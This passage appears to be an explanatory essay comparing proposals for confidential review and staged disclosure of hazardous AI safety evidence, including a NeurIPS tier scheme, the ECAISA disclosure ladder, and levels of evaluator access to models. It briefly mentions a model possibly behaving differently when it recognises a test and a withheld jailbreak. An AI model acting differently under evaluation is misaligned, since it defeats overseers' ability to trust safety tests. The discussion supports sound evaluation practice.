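NeurIPS would send each case to a host with the right expertise, such as a government institute for weapons tests or a specialist evaluator for hacking. The conference would not own the secure system, but its organisers would choose the host, so authors could not pick a lenient one.

NeurIPS reviewers do not normally know who wrote a paper, and the proposal tries to preserve this by telling the host, but not the panel, who the authors are. Panel members could not step aside over a conflict of interest with a company they could not identify, so the host would have to check for conflicts. However, experts who examined a leading company's model would often recognise it.

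The rollout would take three years. In the first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to its author checklist, and ordinary reviewers would check that the inventory was complete and coherent. Authors who chose Tier 2 that year could not yet show their evidence to a confidential panel. The panel would start as a pilot in the second year, with at most five papers per conference cycle. In the third year, NeurIPS would add the labels and the penalties, which range from a request for revision to rejection. It would also invite two other large conferences, ICML and ICLR, to adopt the rules.

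### Three claims from an invented paper

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the rules with an invented paper, which argues that a form of refusal training keeps a model called Frontier-7B below a danger threshold for help with weapons. If the name means seven billion parameters, developers would have to train the model on about 240 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, far more than they normally use for a model of that size. The paper is therefore probably in scope only because it tests for weapons help.

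| Claim | Evidence | Tier | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stays below the danger threshold | 2,400 private prompts | 2 | A strong conclusion, within limits the panel sets |
| Refusals on a public test rise from 71% to 94% | Public prompts | 1 | An ordinary scientific result |
| Monitoring found no escalation of incidents over 90 days | Internal records | 3 | Background only |

The example actually describes the training as one that "reduces" refusals from 71% to 94%, evidently a slip for "raises".

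For the first claim, the panel receives the prompts, the grading instructions, the reason for the threshold, the score for each prompt and access to the model. It finds the claim adequately supported, with three caveats. The AI grader's scores differed from those of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors did not allow for this when comparing the result with the threshold. They also did not test the model as an agent with tools, or check whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test.

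If the 8% rate held across all 2,400 prompts, about 190 grades would be in doubt, which could change the conclusion if the result was close to the threshold. The authors had described the grader's error rate as "not estimated", even though they gave the panel scores from the sample. Confidential review would have added information that readers could not have learned from the authors' account.

The invented panel misses a larger problem. The authors tested a version of the model with its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to measure what the model can do, but it cannot show that refusal training made the model safer. An outside reader could spot the mistake from the description of the tested version, without seeing any dangerous prompts, so requiring that description is valuable even without a panel.

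### ECAISA's rules for withholding material

The NeurIPS proposal begins when authors submit a paper. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes rules for the earlier decision whether to withhold something. These rules are part of ECAISA, a code of eight principles for safety research that also covers practices such as reporting failed experiments and recording uncertainty. ECAISA's disclosure ladder has four levels.

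| Level | What happens to the material | Closest release tier |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authors publish it | Open |
| L1 | The authors publish it with dangerous parts removed | Open, with some parts withheld |
| L2 | Vetted outsiders receive it under agreed terms | Gated |
| L3 | The authors announce that it exists and release it later | Closed for now, then open |

L2 specifies who may have the material, and L3 specifies when it may be released. A transcript with working weapon instructions is a poor fit for L3 and would probably have to stay at L2 indefinitely.

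Researchers could not choose a restricted level without a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study and at least one outside expert on the subject. Companies could use their internal safety team for proprietary knowledge, but higher-stakes claims would still need a named outside reviewer. Claims used to justify releasing a model would need a standing board that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical research.

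The committee would have to complete a five-part justification. For the hypothetical university team whose jailbreak works on three companies' models, it might look like this:

| Part | Possible entry for the jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how and on what scale | Anyone with a chatbot account could copy the prompts |
| How likely and how serious the harm is | Misuse is likely; the worst replies could help someone injure many people |
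| Whether a precaution would reduce the risk | The paper can describe the method in outline; vetted replicators can receive the prompts |
| Disclosure level | L1 for the paper, L2 for the prompts |
| When to reconsider | When all three companies report a fix, or on 1 June 2027 |

Any missing part would by itself be a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would record the kind of material the team withheld, the disclosure level, the date for reconsidering it and the names of the committee members. The dangerous material would stay private.

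People could challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A new committee would then review the decision, and at least half of its members would need to have had no part in making it. None of the four papers offers a comparable process, although Sheng and colleagues plan to revisit their decisions when capabilities, policies or patterns of misuse change.

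The two proposals could work together. An ECAISA committee could decide what to withhold before submission, and the NeurIPS panel could then judge whether the remaining evidence supported the claim. Their labels would need to change first. In the NeurIPS proposal, "T3" marks evidence too restricted to support a decision to release a model, but in ECAISA it marks a claim that is used to justify such a decision and requires the strongest evidence. "L3" means delayed release in ECAISA, but in BioDisclose it means a reply that contains a complete dangerous procedure.

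### Navaie's pilot and audit

Navaie supports the case for ECAISA with two small studies. The first was a pilot that looked for five good practices in ten papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and only one met the pilot's standard for disclosure. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result.

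Navaie calculates that a result of zero in ten papers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. Navaie also classified the papers alone, so the pilot cannot show whether others would agree. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, because other teams usually have to see the work first. The result therefore reflects how seldom authors arrange an outside check before publication more than whether anyone checked their work later. Navaie plans a full study of at least 30 papers, with two people classifying each one.

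The second study scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each ECAISA principle. A second person independently scored three of them and gave the same score in 83% of cases. This suggests that other people can use the scoring guide, though three papers is a very small sample. Navaie chose the papers as illustrations and did most of the scoring, and presents the audit only as a test of whether the method is workable.

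Navaie's table gives average scores for independent verification of 0, 0.75, 1 and 1 across the four groups of papers, which contradicts the conclusion that these scores were near zero in every group. Under the scoring guide, a 1 can mean strong internal checks with no independent ones, so outside verification may still have been rare. The scores for recording uncertainty were zero in every group. Neither study shows that papers following the code are more reliable, and Navaie proposes later trials to test this.

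### How much reviewers can see

Even a developer that publishes a good deal can leave outsiders unable to check its claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, as an example. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published separate evaluations.

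Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk report and relied largely on internal methods to test the model's abilities, so outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims. Anthropic's policy does promise outside reviewers a private version of its risk reports.

The value of private access depends on what reviewers can see and do with it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access for outside evaluators:

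- At the lowest level, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its replies, and receive little information about it.
- At the middle level, they can also see some of the model's internal workings and receive substantial information.
- At the highest level, they have full access to the model's internals, can train it further and receive comprehensive information.

Evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous ability when they have more access and time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The NeurIPS proposal requires private access for Tier 2 but does not specify how much, so one panel might receive only transcripts while another could query the model. Stating the level of access in the panel's public statement would help readers judge how much to rely on the review.

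### How authors could misuse the tiers

Authors could most easily abuse a tier by calling embarrassing evidence dangerous. Under the NeurIPS proposal, moving evidence to Tier 3 would weaken their claim. Tier 2 is more tempting because it lets them support a strong conclusion while avoiding public scrutiny. The panel could move evidence to Tier 1 if it was not sensitive, and NeurIPS could reject a paper that claimed Tier 2 without a good-faith reason. However, the panel could take only five papers per cycle, so it could not examine every doubtful case.

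Navaie would add a lottery to select some high-stakes claims for independent verification, so a company could not steer reviewers towards its best work. Navaie doesn't set the proportion, but if it were one in ten, a company with five such claims would have about a 41% chance of facing at least one check. Authors would also publish a hash for each important file, which would stop them from quietly replacing an artefact after it was selected.

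### Independence, leaks and cost

Few people can judge a weapons test, and many of them have worked with the companies that run such tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues rely on fixed terms, access logs and strict rules on conflicts of interest, but stricter rules leave fewer qualified reviewers. The proposals also differ on whether to name reviewers. Navaie would print their names so that reviewers are careful and challengers have someone to answer them. The NeurIPS panel would sign its statements by role, which would protect members from pressure but make it harder for outsiders to notice a pattern of lenient decisions.

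A secure system with no downloads greatly reduces the risk of a leak, though reviewers can still remember what they read. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They recommend temporary accounts, access to only the necessary material, and an interface that lets evaluators study a model without obtaining its weights. These measures protect a company's secrets well, but for the most dangerous tests, even a small chance of a leak may be too high. The NeurIPS proposal allows for this with Tier 3.

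Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the panel would spend 40 to 60 hours on each paper, or 200 to 300 hours for the five-paper pilot. A hundred papers would take 4,000 to 6,000 hours, about a year's work for two or three full-time reviewers. A large conference could afford that, but the estimate leaves out the authors' time and assumes the hosts would provide the secure systems. To cover costs, Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute important claims. Navaie warns that without such support, the extra work would favour large laboratories over poorer ones.

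### Whether companies would take part

Companies could avoid all these rules by publishing on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit papers to NeurIPS because peer review gives their work legitimacy, and that a company's inability to satisfy even Tier 2 would be informative. This reply may persuade research teams that value a conference paper. It is less convincing for the claims that matter most to the public, because companies usually justify releasing a model in their own risk reports and system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and safety tests). Conferences cannot control what companies redact from those documents.

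Navaie takes the problem more seriously and expects a company that adopts the code on its own to lose time to competitors that don't. Navaie proposes changing the incentives through conference requirements, research funding and regulation. Regulators and government buyers could impose requirements on company reports that never go through peer review. A rule limited to conferences would mostly bind academics, who already share more than companies do.

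Neither proposal reported that any conference, funder or company had adopted its rules. Authors could start with the parts that need no panel by listing their safety claims and publishing a reason and a review date for each artefact they withhold.
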